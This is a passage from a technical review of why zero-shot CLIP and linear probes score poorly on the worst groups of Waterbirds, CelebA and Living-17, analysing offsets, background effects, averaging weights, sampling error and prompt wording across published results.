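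The offset, too, could come from prompts that happen to favour one class or from a class whose birds are hard to recognise. If many waterbirds looked like ordinary birds to CLIP, their margins would be lower on both backgrounds and the estimated offset would turn negative. The accuracies for two classes are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### What a better offset would do

If the same constant is added to every margin, a model's worst-group accuracy is highest when that constant makes the two mismatched groups equally accurate. For ViT-H/14, adding 0.40 would move those groups' z-values from −0.57 and −0.22 to −0.18 and +0.18, and the model would then get 57.0% of each group right.

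The last column of the next table shows the opposite change, which removes the background effect and leaves the offset unchanged. This change moves both groups of each class to the midpoint of their z-values.

| CLIP model | Worst group as reported | With the best single offset | With no background effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 34.6% | 46.6% | 65.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.9% | 57.5% | 70.9% |
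| ViT-L/14 | 52.5% | 62.1% | 80.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 41.3% | 57.0% | 55.4% |

A single constant raises worst-group accuracy by 7 to 16 points but leaves the classifier just as sensitive to the background. ViT-B/32 would still get fewer than half of its worst group right. Removing the background effect would help the first three models considerably more. For ViT-H/14, the two changes would help about equally, so its 41% accuracy is due as much to the position of the boundary as to the background. Both changes together would raise it to about 74%.

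Finding the best constant requires labelled images from the mismatched groups, so these figures are useful for diagnosis, but a zero-shot user could not obtain them. Researchers sometimes search for a better boundary without describing it that way. Changing the prompt template can shift the offset, along with the other two effects, and Zhang and Ré chose the template for each dataset by its worst-group accuracy on the labelled validation split. Their zero-shot scores therefore depend partly on the benchmark's group labels. Other corrections amount to a separate offset for each background, which can cancel the background effect.

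### How far to trust the estimates

The margin model has three numbers to explain four accuracies, so it cannot fit them exactly. If the formula for worst-group accuracy is applied to the estimated effects, it misses the reported scores by 2 to 7 points, and the largest miss is for ViT-L/14. (The table above avoids this error by starting from the groups' actual z-values.)

The misfit has a pattern. In all four models the background seems to affect landbirds more than waterbirds.

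| CLIP model | Background effect on landbirds | Background effect on waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1.60 | 1.36 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.35 | 1.06 |
| ViT-L/14 | 1.61 | 0.89 |
| ViT-H/14 | 1.21 | 0.71 |

Sampling error is too small to explain the differences for the last two models, but they could arise if the assumption of equal spread is wrong. If waterbirds' margins are more spread out, the same shift is fewer standard deviations for them. Their spread would have to be 1.2 to 1.8 times as large as that of landbirds. Allowing for this, the best single offset would give worst-group accuracies of 47.6%, 56.7%, 64.8% and 52.9%, in the order of the table. Every model would still gain, but ViT-H/14 would gain 12 points instead of 16. ViT-H/14 has the smallest background effect in both columns, so that ranking does not depend on equal spread in the two classes.

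The other possibility is that the effects of bird and background do not simply add up. Peng and colleagues split CLIP's similarity score into parts for the object, its context, and the interaction between them, plus a remainder. They argue that contrastive training strengthens the interaction for pairs that often occur together. The margin model has no interaction term, so an interaction between particular birds and particular scenes would appear in it as unequal background effects. We cannot tell from group accuracies whether the cause is spread or interaction. That would require the margin of every image, which would also show whether the noise is close to normal. Anyone with the model and the test images can easily compute these margins.

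### The gap depends on how the average is weighted

Researchers often report a "gap" alongside the worst-group score, the average accuracy minus the worst-group accuracy, and treat a large gap as a sign of poor robustness. Its size depends heavily on how the average is weighted. For ViT-L/14, counting every test image once gives an average of 75.7%. Weighting the groups by their shares of the biased training split, as researchers do for trained networks, gives 92.8%. This increases the gap from 23 to 40 points for the same predictions.

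| CLIP model | Average, test-split weights | Gap | Average, training-split weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 64.9% | 30.3 | 87.4% | 52.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.2% | 26.3 | 91.7% | 40.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.7% | 23.1 | 92.8% | 40.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.6% | 36.3 | 88.6% | 47.4 |

The choice of weights even changes which model has the largest gap, from ViT-H/14 with test-split weights to ViT-B/32 with training-split weights. The training-split average is high because the matched groups make up 95% of that split and CLIP does well on most of them. CLIP was never trained on that split, so the benchmark's correlation enters the average through the weights.

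Training-split weights are still used for trained models. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights its average by the group sizes in the training data. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports a second average that weights all groups equally. In that paper, an ordinarily trained Waterbirds network averages 98.1% with training-split weights and 88.1% with equal weights. Its worst-group accuracy is 70.7%, so the gap is about 27 points with the first average and 17 with the second.

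Papers on zero-shot CLIP are not consistent in how they weight the groups when they report average accuracy. The averages in Peng and colleagues match test-split weights, as the check on their columns showed. Zhang and Ré do not name their weights where they report the scores, but one of their results rules out the plain average over test images. Their linear probe on CLIP's ResNet-50 embeddings has a worst-group accuracy of 7.9% and an average of 93.5%. Even if the worst group was one of the small ones and the probe labelled every other test image correctly, it would have missed 591 of 5,794 images, which limits the plain average to 89.8%. Equal weights would limit it to 77.0%. Training-split weights allow up to 98.9%, so the paper very probably used them, including for the zero-shot rows of the same table.

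This matters when comparing papers. For zero-shot CLIP with the ResNet-50 encoder, Zhang and Ré report 36.6% worst-group accuracy and a gap of 55.6 points, while Lu and colleagues report 35.4% and a gap of 45.3 points. Zhang and Ré's gap is 10 points larger even though their worst-group accuracy is slightly higher. Different weights could explain this, but the prompts also differed ("This is a picture of a …" and "a photo of a …"). Lu and colleagues do not state their weights either. Their ViT-L/14 result is incompatible with equal weights but fits both of the other conventions.

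### Sampling error and the worst group

Lu and colleagues describe their results as deterministic because none of the methods they compare involves training. The same classifier will give the same score on the same images, but the test images are a sample, and a different set of waterbirds on forest backgrounds would give a somewhat different score.

This error depends on which group is worst, because the groups differ in size. ViT-H/14's worst-group accuracy of 41.3% comes from the 642 waterbirds on land and has a margin of error of about 4 points. ViT-B/32's 34.6% comes from 2,255 landbirds on water and has a margin of about 2 points. The estimated background effects have margins of roughly 0.1, so those for ViT-B/16 (1.20) and ViT-L/14 (1.25) are indistinguishable. ViT-H/14's effect of 0.96 is lower than both by more than chance would readily explain.

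Papers that report only the minimum accuracy often don't name the worst group, but the decimals sometimes identify it, because a group's accuracy must be a whole number divided by the group's size. In the standard Waterbirds test split, a landbird group has 2,255 images and a waterbird group has 642. Lu and colleagues report 41.37% for ViT-B/32, which matches 933 out of 2,255 but no whole number out of 642. Their 35.36% for ResNet-50 matches 227 out of 642 but no whole number out of 2,255. If they used the standard split, the worst group consisted of landbirds for ViT-B/32 and waterbirds for ResNet-50, so the worst class changes between encoders in their results too.

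The same calculation shows, more surprisingly, that the worst group on CelebA was not blond men, the group that clearly breaks the dataset's correlation. Lu and colleagues report 69.69% for zero-shot CLIP with ResNet-50. The test split has 180 blond men, so 125 correct answers would give 69.44% and 126 would give 70.00%. No number of correct answers among the 2,480 blond women gives 69.69% either. The worst group must therefore have been non-blond women or non-blond men, whom the classifier too often called blond. This may be due to an offset towards "blond", or to the prompt for the other class, which said "dark hair" although the label covers everyone who is not blond, including people with grey hair. Both non-blond groups are large, so the margin of error is only about 1 point.

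Taking the minimum introduces an error of its own, one that runs in a consistent direction. Suppose that a classifier is truly 50% accurate on both mismatched groups of Waterbirds. In any particular test set, one group will do slightly better than that by luck and the other slightly worse, and worst-group accuracy always reports the lower figure. Good luck in one group never makes up for bad luck in the other. The expected minimum is therefore below 50%, by an amount that depends on the two standard errors:

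expected shortfall = √(s₁² + s₂²) / √(2π)

With standard errors of 1.05 and 1.97 points, the shortfall is about 0.9 points. It grows with more groups and fewer images per group. On a test set with 100 images in each of four groups, such as the reduced version of CelebA, a classifier that was truly 80% accurate on every group would have a worst-group accuracy of about 76% on average.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) examines the same problem in measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups. It simulates noisy group scores and compares each summary measure with its true value. Noise alone can make groups look unequal, and the paper warns that developers may give up more accuracy than necessary to reduce a disparity that is partly noise.

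For uncorrected CLIP on Waterbirds, the shortfall is usually negligible because one group is clearly worse than the rest. The mismatched groups are 13 to 30 points apart in all four of Peng and colleagues' models, so chance is very unlikely to change which one is lowest. The shortfall matters more for methods that make the groups equal, since their reported minimum will tend to be a little too low and their gap will almost never reach zero.

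## The same image embeddings with and without training on the biased split

A classifier's four group accuracies can separate an offset from a background effect, but they can't show where either came from. It helps to classify the same CLIP image embeddings twice, first with weights from the prompts and then with weights fitted to the biased split. Zhang and Ré did this in 2022, in the study that introduced worst-group testing of zero-shot CLIP. Most earlier evaluations of such models measured only average accuracy.

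Zhang and Ré tested 11 models on 9 benchmarks. Seven of the models were versions of CLIP, two were versions of a similar model called CLOOB, and two were language models. The benchmarks ranged from birds and faces to satellite images and product reviews. Zhang and Ré found noticeable gaps between average and worst-group accuracy on all but two benchmarks. For four benchmarks, they also reported the scores of linear probes trained on the same embeddings. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the average in brackets.

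| Benchmark | CLIP version | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 74.0% (81.9%) | 11.9% (94.7%) |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 62.1% (71.9%) | 28.3% (94.7%) |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 36.6% (92.2%) | 7.9% (93.5%) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 25.7% (87.3%) | 65.9% (97.6%) |
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | 6.0% (86.7%) | 53.3% (90.8%) |
| Living-17 | ViT-L/14 | 4.0% (86.6%) | 84.0% (98.6%) |
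| CIFAR-10.02 | ResNet-50 | 39.1% (69.9%) | 51.3% (77.7%) |
| CIFAR-10.02 | ViT-L/14 | 72.0% (93.2%) | 87.5% (96.1%) |

### The fall on CelebA

With ResNet-50, training a probe on CelebA raised average accuracy by about 13 points but cut worst-group accuracy by 62 points. The photographs, image encoder and embeddings were the same with and without training, so they can't explain the drop. Only the classifier weights differed, and the probe learned its weights from the biased split.

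Zhang and Ré do not name the probe's worst group, but it must have been blond men. If the probe had got only 11.9% of blond women right, its average could not have reached 90%. The same is true of the two non-blond groups, which are larger. Zero-shot CLIP scored at least 74.0% on every group, so it labelled at least 134 of the 180 blond men in the test split correctly, while the probe got about 21 right. The embeddings of most of these men therefore contained usable evidence of blond hair, but training on the split produced weights that overrode it, which is the effect the benchmark was designed to detect.

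The split could have caused this in two ways, because both blond men and blond people overall are rare in it. Only 15% of the training images show blond people, so a classifier fitted for average accuracy will tend to answer "not blond" in doubtful cases. That would lower accuracy on blond women too, but the probe had to classify about two-thirds of them correctly to reach its average of 94.7%, even if it got every non-blond person right. The rarity of blond hair alone would not produce a gap of more than 50 points between blond women and blond men.

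The zero-shot classifier tends to err in the opposite direction. Its average accuracy of 81.9% implies that it called at least a sixth of the non-blond people blond. Zhang and Ré also tried an existing method that averages the weights of the zero-shot classifier and the probe, in a proportion chosen using labelled validation images. With ResNet-50, the combined classifier reached 85.6% on the worst group of CelebA, well above either classifier alone. This would make sense if their opposite biases partly cancelled.

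The fall holds across repeated runs. *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) repeated the ResNet-50 probe several times and got 13.1% on CelebA, with a spread of 0.9 points. It also trained a probe to recognise high cheekbones, another CelebA attribute. Training raised average accuracy from 50.5% to 84.8%, but also widened the gap between the sexes in how often the classifier recognised high cheekbones, from 5.8 to 19.0 points. The small gap before training is not a sign of fairness, because 50.5% on a yes-or-no question is close to guessing, and random guessing would give both sexes the same accuracy.

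### Waterbirds falls with one encoder and rises with another

On Waterbirds, the ResNet-50 probe had a worst-group accuracy of 7.9% and an average of 93.5%. If the average weights each group by its share of the training split, the worst group was one of the two mismatched groups, and the probe scored at least 75% on the same class against its usual background. Changing the background therefore changed accuracy on that class by at least 67 points.

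Yang and colleagues report all four zero-shot accuracies for the same encoder in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, using prompts that differ from Zhang and Ré's.

| CLIP version | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.44% | 44.92% | 59.03% | 91.59% |
| ViT-L/14@336px | 99.29% | 90.20% | 33.96% | 55.61% |

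Zero-shot ResNet-50 loses 49 points of accuracy on landbirds and 33 on waterbirds when the background changes. Converted to z-values as in the margin model, these drops are background effects of 1.6 and 1.2, compared with at least 2.1 for the probe. Training on the biased split made the classifier more sensitive to the background, which is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' inference.

But with ViT-L/14, training on the biased split raised worst-group accuracy from 25.7% to 65.9%. Training rewards the use of the background, but it also provides thousands of labelled bird images that can correct errors from the prompts, and the change in accuracy is the net effect of both.

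Yang and colleagues' second row suggests that the labels corrected an offset towards "landbird". The row is for ViT-L/14@336px, a version of ViT-L/14 that OpenAI trained further on larger images. It does badly on waterbirds against either background, which points to a strong offset. In the margin model, the best boundary would raise its worst-group accuracy from 34% to about 67% without changing the background effect. This is close to the 65.9% of Zhang and Ré's probe. For ResNet-50, the best boundary would give only about 52%, so a better offset could not have helped nearly as much.

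The embeddings also differ between encoders. Dehdashtian and colleagues measured how strongly each encoder's Waterbirds embeddings depend on the bird and on the background, using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero when two things are unrelated. Dependence on the bird was 0.185 for ViT-L/14 and 0.142 for ResNet-50. Dependence on the background was 0.239 for ViT-L/14 and 0.382 for ResNet-50. A second statistic ranked the encoders the same way. So a probe trained on ResNet-50 embeddings has more information about the background to exploit and less about the bird.

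### A low score without a planted shortcut

Living-17 serves as a control for the zero-shot scores. It belongs to BREEDS, a family of benchmarks made from ImageNet, and its 17 classes are broad kinds of animal. The groups within a class are subclasses, such as gibbons and gorillas within "ape". Nobody gave these images a shortcut that goes along with the label, and Zhang and Ré list nearly equal group sizes, from 1,009 to 1,076 training images. (They also write that they added only 5% of the images from some subclasses, which does not fit those sizes. This affects how to read the probe's score but not the zero-shot one.)

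Zero-shot CLIP nevertheless classified only 6.0% of the worst subclass correctly with ResNet-50 and 4.0% with ViT-L/14, both far below its Waterbirds scores. The most likely reason is that a broad class name fits some subclasses poorly. For instance, CLIP might classify a gibbon as a monkey, which is another of the 17 classes. Background could also contribute, since related animals live in different places, but the low score isn't evidence that it does. Worst-group accuracy can therefore be very low even on a benchmark with no planted shortcut and no rare group.

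Scores on Living-17 and Waterbirds can't be compared directly, because Living-17 has 17 classes and Waterbirds has two. Guessing would get about 6% right on Living-17 and 50% on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, an accuracy of 36.6% means that most images in the group fall on the wrong side of a single boundary. On Living-17, an image is misclassified if any of the 16 wrong classes is closer to it than the right one. The 17 class names also allow more near-synonyms and overlapping meanings than the single pair "landbird" and "waterbird".

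Worst-group accuracy on Living-17 is also a minimum over more and smaller groups. There are at least 34, and since ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per category, 6.0% probably means that CLIP classified three of 50 images correctly. Random variation alone would not produce so low a minimum. If CLIP were equally accurate on all 34 groups, at the reported average of 86.7%, the lowest group score would typically still be about 77%.

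The wording of the prompts accounts for part of the low score. Zhang and Ré also tried prompts that include group information, such as "a waterbird on a land background". These prompts raised worst-group accuracy on Living-17 to 30.0% with ResNet-50 and 48.0% with ViT-L/14. This fits the explanation that the broad class names lowered the score, though both models still misclassified most images in the worst subclass.

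Training on Living-17 raised the worst-group score with both encoders, whereas training on CelebA lowered it. Training also raised the score on CIFAR-10.02, where each class mixes pictures from two source datasets and the largest group has about nine times as many training images as the smallest. Unequal group sizes alone therefore do not make a probe worse than the zero-shot classifier. This comparison is rough because the imbalance is greater on CelebA (16 to 1 among blond people) and Waterbirds (19 to 1 among waterbirds).

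### Why two ordinary probes differ by 53 points

Dai and Joshi also trained an ordinary probe on Waterbirds embeddings from a CLIP ResNet. Its worst-group accuracy was 61.37%, compared with 7.9% for Zhang and Ré's probe. The zero-shot scores in the two papers are almost equal (36.14% and 36.6%), so the difference probably comes from how each team trained its probe, not from the embeddings.

Zhang and Ré used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, for up to 100 passes through the data. Dai and Joshi made only one pass and did not report their learning rate, which sets the size of each step. One pass with large steps can change a probe's weights more than 100 passes with tiny ones, so we can't tell which probe was better trained from the number of passes alone.

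Other evidence suggests that Zhang and Ré's probe was undertrained. A rule that used only the background would average 95% with training-split weights. Their probe averaged 93.5%, so it fitted the split less well than that rule, while Dai and Joshi's averaged 96.62%. Zhang and Ré tried learning rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 and chose the largest, so an even larger one might have done better. Sagawa and colleagues' networks also scored far lower after a single pass than after full training, as one would expect if a classifier learns the background before the bird. Undertraining is the most likely explanation, but it isn't established without Dai and Joshi's settings.

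Dehdashtian and colleagues followed Zhang and Ré's setup and got a worst-group accuracy of 13.2% with a spread of 0.7 points, so the low score comes from the training recipe, not an unlucky run. Yang and colleagues tuned their own learning rates, trained only the final projection layers of CLIP's ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, and reached 54.4%. Models other than CLIP are also sensitive to training choices. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that switching between three ways of balancing the training data dramatically changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA but hardly changed average accuracy.

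The drop from 36.6% to 7.9% is therefore a poor measure of how strong the Waterbirds shortcut is. With Dai and Joshi's recipe, training on the same biased split raised the ResNet score by 25 points. The CelebA result is firmer. Dai and Joshi's ordinary probes scored 38.89% with the ResNet and 47.22% with the ViT, well above Zhang and Ré's probes but still below every zero-shot CelebA score that Zhang and Ré or Dehdashtian and colleagues report.

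### Balancing the groups

Comparing two trained probes is a better way to isolate the split's correlation. Dai and Joshi trained one probe normally and the other with more weight on images from rare groups, a linear version of the retraining that Izmailov and colleagues used. Both probes learned the classes from labelled images, so learning from labels cannot explain the difference between them.

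| Benchmark and classifier | ViT, worst group | ViT, average | ResNet, worst group | ResNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, zero-shot | 35.67% | 90.41% | 36.14% | 92.89% |
| Waterbirds, ordinary probe | 72.27% | 97.83% | 61.37% | 96.62% |
| Waterbirds, group-balanced probe | 85.67% | 97.45% | 80.37% | 94.19% |
| CelebA, ordinary probe | 47.22% | 94.78% | 38.89% | 95.29% |
| CelebA, group-balanced probe | 89.38% | 90.70% | 89.77% | 91.38% |

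Balancing the groups added 13 points on Waterbirds with the ViT and 19 with the ResNet, and 42 and 51 on CelebA. So the ordinary ViT probe on Waterbirds had learned the shortcut, even though it scored twice as high as the zero-shot classifier. On CelebA, balancing the groups also balances the classes, and part of the gain may come from no longer treating blond hair as rare. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) tested class balancing on its own, without group labels. It found that training a network on unbalanced classes did not hurt performance as long as the last layer was then retrained on balanced ones.

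### Information that the prompts leave unused

The group-balanced probe reached 85.67% worst-group accuracy on the same ViT embeddings from which the zero-shot classifier got 35.67%. Most of the zero-shot errors on the worst group therefore arise because the two prompts combine the embeddings' information about the bird badly, not because that information is missing.

Zero-shot CLIP classifies each image using only the component of its embedding along a single direction, the vector w set by the prompts. A probe can use any direction, and training on labelled images finds one that separates the classes better.

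The part of the embedding that the zero-shot classifier doesn't use also contains information about the background. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removed the directions of both class prompts from the ResNet-50 embeddings and trained a classifier on what was left. It misclassified 80.4% of the worst group's training images, which matches 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Strong background information had survived the removal, and the classifier learned to use it from the biased split. Training gives a probe access to more information about both the bird and the background, and the balance of the training data determines which it relies on.

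Dai and Joshi checked how widely this holds by training group-balanced probes for 29 CelebA attributes whose frequency differs between women and men, such as straight hair, narrow eyes and hats. With ViT-L/14, the probes for more than 25 of the 29 attributes reached at least 75% accuracy on their worst group, and the best five exceeded 95%.

An accurate probe shows that a linear classifier trained on labels can recover the class from the embeddings, but it does not show which feature misled the zero-shot classifier. A Waterbirds probe also learns things unrelated to shortcuts, such as Sagawa and colleagues' decision to count mallards and albatrosses as one class, which the prompt "a photo of a waterbird" may not convey. Zhang and Ré add that embeddings may lack the necessary information when the images differ greatly from the pretraining images.

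### Which CelebA group is worst for zero-shot CLIP

For ordinary trained probes, the worst group is blond men, since no other group is small enough to be consistent with the average accuracies. For zero-shot CLIP, published statements conflict. Yang and colleagues left CelebA out of their experiments because CLIP's accuracy did not fall for blond men, but they give no figures. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), which tests 194 models, states that blond men typically have the worst score. That statement appears in the paper's introduction of the benchmark, which also notes that blond men are the smallest group. *SegDebias* likewise cites earlier work for a disparity between blond women and blond men.

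Zhang and Ré, like Dehdashtian and colleagues, report only the worst-group and average accuracies for zero-shot CelebA, not the accuracies for all four groups. The decimals again show which of these scores could come from a group of 180 men.

| Zero-shot result | Worst group | Nearest possible scores for blond men | Could it be blond men? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré, ResNet-50 | 74.0% | 73.9%, 74.4% | No |
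| Zhang and Ré, ViT-L/14 | 62.1% | 61.7%, 62.2% | No |
| Dehdashtian and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 75.6%, 76.1% | No |
| Dehdashtian and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 72.8% | Yes |

Three of the four scores cannot be accuracies on blond men, and neither can Lu and colleagues' score for ResNet-50. The fourth could be 131 correct out of 180 blond men, but it could equally be 1,805 correct out of 2,480 blond women. On this evidence, Yang and colleagues are right for at least several combinations of encoder and prompts.

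The averages also suggest which groups did worse. Zhang and Ré's ViT-L/14 scored at least 62.1% on every group but averaged only 71.9%. Blond people are too rare in CelebA to account for more than about 6 of the 28 points of error, so CLIP must have misclassified at least a quarter of the non-blond people as blond. The worst group was therefore probably non-blond women or non-blond men.

Sarridis and colleagues may still be right about their own models. Their prompts for the non-blond class cover six hair colours as well as "brunette" and "bald", which could lead the models to classify more ambiguous images as non-blond and make blond men the group with the lowest accuracy.

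CLIP could classify blond men accurately and still associate gender with hair colour. If it associates women with blond hair and also leans towards "blond" in general, both tendencies push a non-blond woman's margin towards "blond", but they oppose each other for a blond man. Non-blond women would then be the worst group, and blond men might do quite well. If the worst group were non-blond men, there would be little reason to suspect this association. We cannot tell the two cases apart from the published scores, because both non-blond groups are so large that almost any percentage could come from either.

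*SpurLens* asked Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images in words, whether the person in each picture had blond hair. The model was right for 96.63% of blond men and 98.28% of blond women. These figures rule out the severe failure on blond men found in trained classifiers, but they have the same limit because they do not cover people without blond hair. The study also found that many of the model's apparent errors involved hair whose colour is ambiguous even to people, so part of the remaining error comes from CelebA's labels.

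## Experiments that change the prompts

A zero-shot classifier's weights come from its class prompts, so researchers can change the classifier without changing the images or the encoders. Any resulting change in the score is due to the prompts. In the margin model, a new prompt can shift the decision offset, the background effect or the bird effect. Most papers report only the worst-group accuracy and an average, not all four group accuracies, but those two figures are sometimes enough to rule out an explanation.

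### Why published baselines disagree

Papers report quite different scores for nominally the same model. Zero-shot CLIP with ViT-L/14 scores 27.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds in *SAGE*, 31.93% in Lu et al., and 52.51% in Peng et al.

The papers differ in more than their prompts. Peng and colleagues used weights trained on LAION-2B and 80 templates per class. Lu and colleagues used one prompt per class ("a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird") and weights from OpenCLIP, a software library that offers several versions of ViT-L/14, but they did not name the version. *SAGE* specifies neither the weights nor the baseline prompt. The test split is less likely to explain the difference in scores, at least for the two higher scores, because both papers' results fit the standard group sizes.

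*SAGE* reports that ViT-L/14 reached 33.3% when averaging 80 templates, 6 points above its baseline but still 19 points below Peng and colleagues' score. If *SAGE* used OpenAI's weights, the pretraining data probably explains more of this gap than the number of templates does. This is tentative, since the two sets of 80 templates may also differ.

On CelebA, *SAGE* and Lu and colleagues report similar zero-shot worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 (74.0% and 73.35%), but this is probably a coincidence, because their scores for other models differ more. Lu and colleagues' score is higher for ViT-B/32 (78.89% versus 68.9%) and lower for ResNet-50 (69.69% versus 75.2%). Zhang and Ré report 62.1% for ViT-L/14.

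Baselines are much closer when papers share a set-up. *SAGE* follows the choice of models in ROBOSHOT, an earlier method that asks a language model which features are irrelevant and removes them from the image embeddings. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues reprint ROBOSHOT's baselines for ALIGN and AltCLIP, two models similar to CLIP. On the worst groups of Waterbirds and CelebA, these differ from the baselines in *SAGE* by at most 1.4 points. (Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' own CLIP baselines match Lu and colleagues' to the last digit, so they are not a separate replication.)

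### Naming the background

One possible remedy is to mention the background in the prompts, so that CLIP has a better match for a waterbird on land than "a photo of a landbird". Lu and colleagues tested this with four prompts, one per group, such as "a photo of a waterbird with a land background". For CelebA, the prompts named the person's gender.

| Benchmark and model | Plain prompts, worst group | Plain prompts, average | Group prompts, worst group | Group prompts, average |
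|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.37% | 68.48% | 43.46% | 66.79% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.93% | 83.72% | 10.44% | 56.12% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 35.36% | 80.64% | 49.84% | 70.96% |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.89% | 84.27% | 74.90% | 80.38% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.35% | 81.20% | 68.94% | 77.86% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 69.69% | 81.58% | 70.59% | 79.48% |

The group prompts lowered ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by more than 21 points but raised ResNet-50's by more than 14. They also lowered worst-group accuracy on skin lesions (from 42.21% to 12.13%), chest X-rays (44.83% to 27.58%) and satellite images (18.06% to 8.75%).

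A change in the offset cannot explain the fall for ViT-L/14, because both classes lost accuracy. The worst group's 10.44% matches 67 correct answers out of 642 and no whole number out of 2,255, so that group consisted of waterbirds. With plain prompts, every group had scored at least 31.93%. The average of 56.12% means that CLIP also misclassified at least 30% of landbirds, compared with at most 21% under plain prompts. (These bounds hold whether the averages use test-split or training-split weights.) The new prompts must therefore have strengthened the background effect or weakened the separation between the two bird classes, and the four group accuracies would show which.

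The ResNet-50 results look more like a changed offset. The worst group with plain prompts was also waterbirds, and its accuracy rose from 35.36% to at least 49.84%. If the average counts each test image once, the error rate on landbirds rose too, from at most 16% to at least 23%. A shift towards "waterbird" would produce both changes without making CLIP any less sensitive to the background.

The large effects of these prompts are surprising, and they suggest that a prompt's embedding is not simply the sum of a part for the bird and a part for the background. If it were, the background part would be the same in "a landbird with a land background" and "a waterbird with a land background", and would cancel when CLIP compares them. The group prompts would then label images much as the plain ones do. One possible reason for the difference is that "landbird with a water background" and "waterbird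 with a land background" consist of the same parts in a different order. A text encoder largely insensitive to word order would give similar embeddings to these two prompts, which matter most for the mismatched groups.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues repeated a test by Lu and colleagues that compared how template wording and the choice of background term affect worst-group accuracy. Both teams used ViT-L/14 and tested their own corrections of CLIP, not plain zero-shot classification. They used three templates, one of them just the bare term, and background terms that were general ("fluid" and "ground"), plain ("water" and "land") or specific (such as "lake" and "farmland"). In each study, worst-group accuracy averaged over the templates was about 13 points lower with general terms than with plain ones, while specific terms did about as well as plain ones. Changing only the template moved the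 score by at most 2.3 points in Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' test and 8.1 in Lu and colleagues'.

These experiments did not change the class names. The two methods use the background terms to guess what scenery an image shows before correcting for it, so a vague term like "fluid" leads to worse guesses. The results are therefore better evidence of how well CLIP recognises scenery from a word than of why "landbird" and "waterbird" fail.

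Lu and colleagues also tested PerceptionCLIP, an earlier method that first infers the background and then puts it in the class prompts. With ViT-B/32, its worst-group accuracy was 59.78% in their main results, but 46.20% and 23.37% when they phrased the background in two other ways. Plain CLIP scored 41.37%, well above the lowest of these.

### Adding words for likely surroundings

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, looked for more useful words to add. Their method, B2T (short for "bias-to-text"), starts from an image classifier trained on the benchmark. It runs a captioning model on the validation images that this classifier gets wrong, extracts common keywords from the captions, and gives each keyword a score:

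keyword score = average similarity to misclassified images − average similarity to correctly classified images

The method computes the score separately for each class, using similarities from CLIP. For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "woods" 2.24, while "bird" scored −0.09 because it fits both sets of images about equally well.

Kim and colleagues then added keywords to the prompts of zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder. They combined each class name with every keyword, as in "a photo of a landbird in the forest", and averaged the resulting text embeddings for each class. The Waterbirds phrases also included "on the dock", "with a surfer" and "with a kite".

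| Words added to the prompts | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 72.7% | 76.2% | 85.2% |
| Group names | 53.7% | 78.0% | 76.7% | 87.0% |
| Keywords with negative scores | 45.4% | 70.8% | 72.9% | 88.0% |
| Keywords with positive scores | 61.7% | 76.9% | 80.0% | 87.2% |

The keywords with negative scores make a good control because they also made the prompts longer and more varied. They lowered the worst-group score on both benchmarks, so the gain from the positive keywords depends on which words they are.

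The table does not show how the keywords changed the classifier. On Waterbirds, the positive keywords raised both worst-group and average accuracy. A weaker background effect would do this, but so would a shift towards "landbird" if landbirds on water had been the worst group. On CelebA, the negative keywords raised average accuracy by 2.8 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.3, which looks more like a change of offset. A shift towards "not blond", the right answer for 87% of the test images, could produce that pattern.

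Using a ResNet-50 encoder on Waterbirds, Kim and colleagues gained 3.4 points by adding group names to the prompts, and Lu and colleagues gained 14.5. Their baselines were 15 points apart. The two studies also added the names differently, since Kim and colleagues combined their phrases with general CLIP templates and averaged the embeddings.

### Choosing a template for each image

*SAGE* keeps the class names and changes the words around them. For each image, the method goes through 80 general templates and computes the image's similarity to every class under each one. It then calculates a separation score for each template:

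separation score = highest class similarity − lowest class similarity

The method keeps the highest-scoring template and assigns the class most similar to the image under that template. This step needs no labels or list of likely shortcuts. A more general version averages the similarities over the best K templates.

With two classes, the separation score is the absolute value of the margin, so the method picks the template that gives the widest margin in either direction, whether or not the resulting label is correct. Suppose a puffin in a forest has a margin of +0.010 under one template and −0.025 under another. The method picks the second and wrongly labels the puffin "landbird". A strong background effect or a large offset can produce a wide margin, just as a clearly recognised bird can.

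The paper argues that a shortcut brings the two class probabilities close together, so a wide separation suggests a less biased template. This fits poorly with its theorem, whose proof assumes that a biased CLIP gives the correct class a probability near zero. The wrong class could then have a much higher probability than the correct one.

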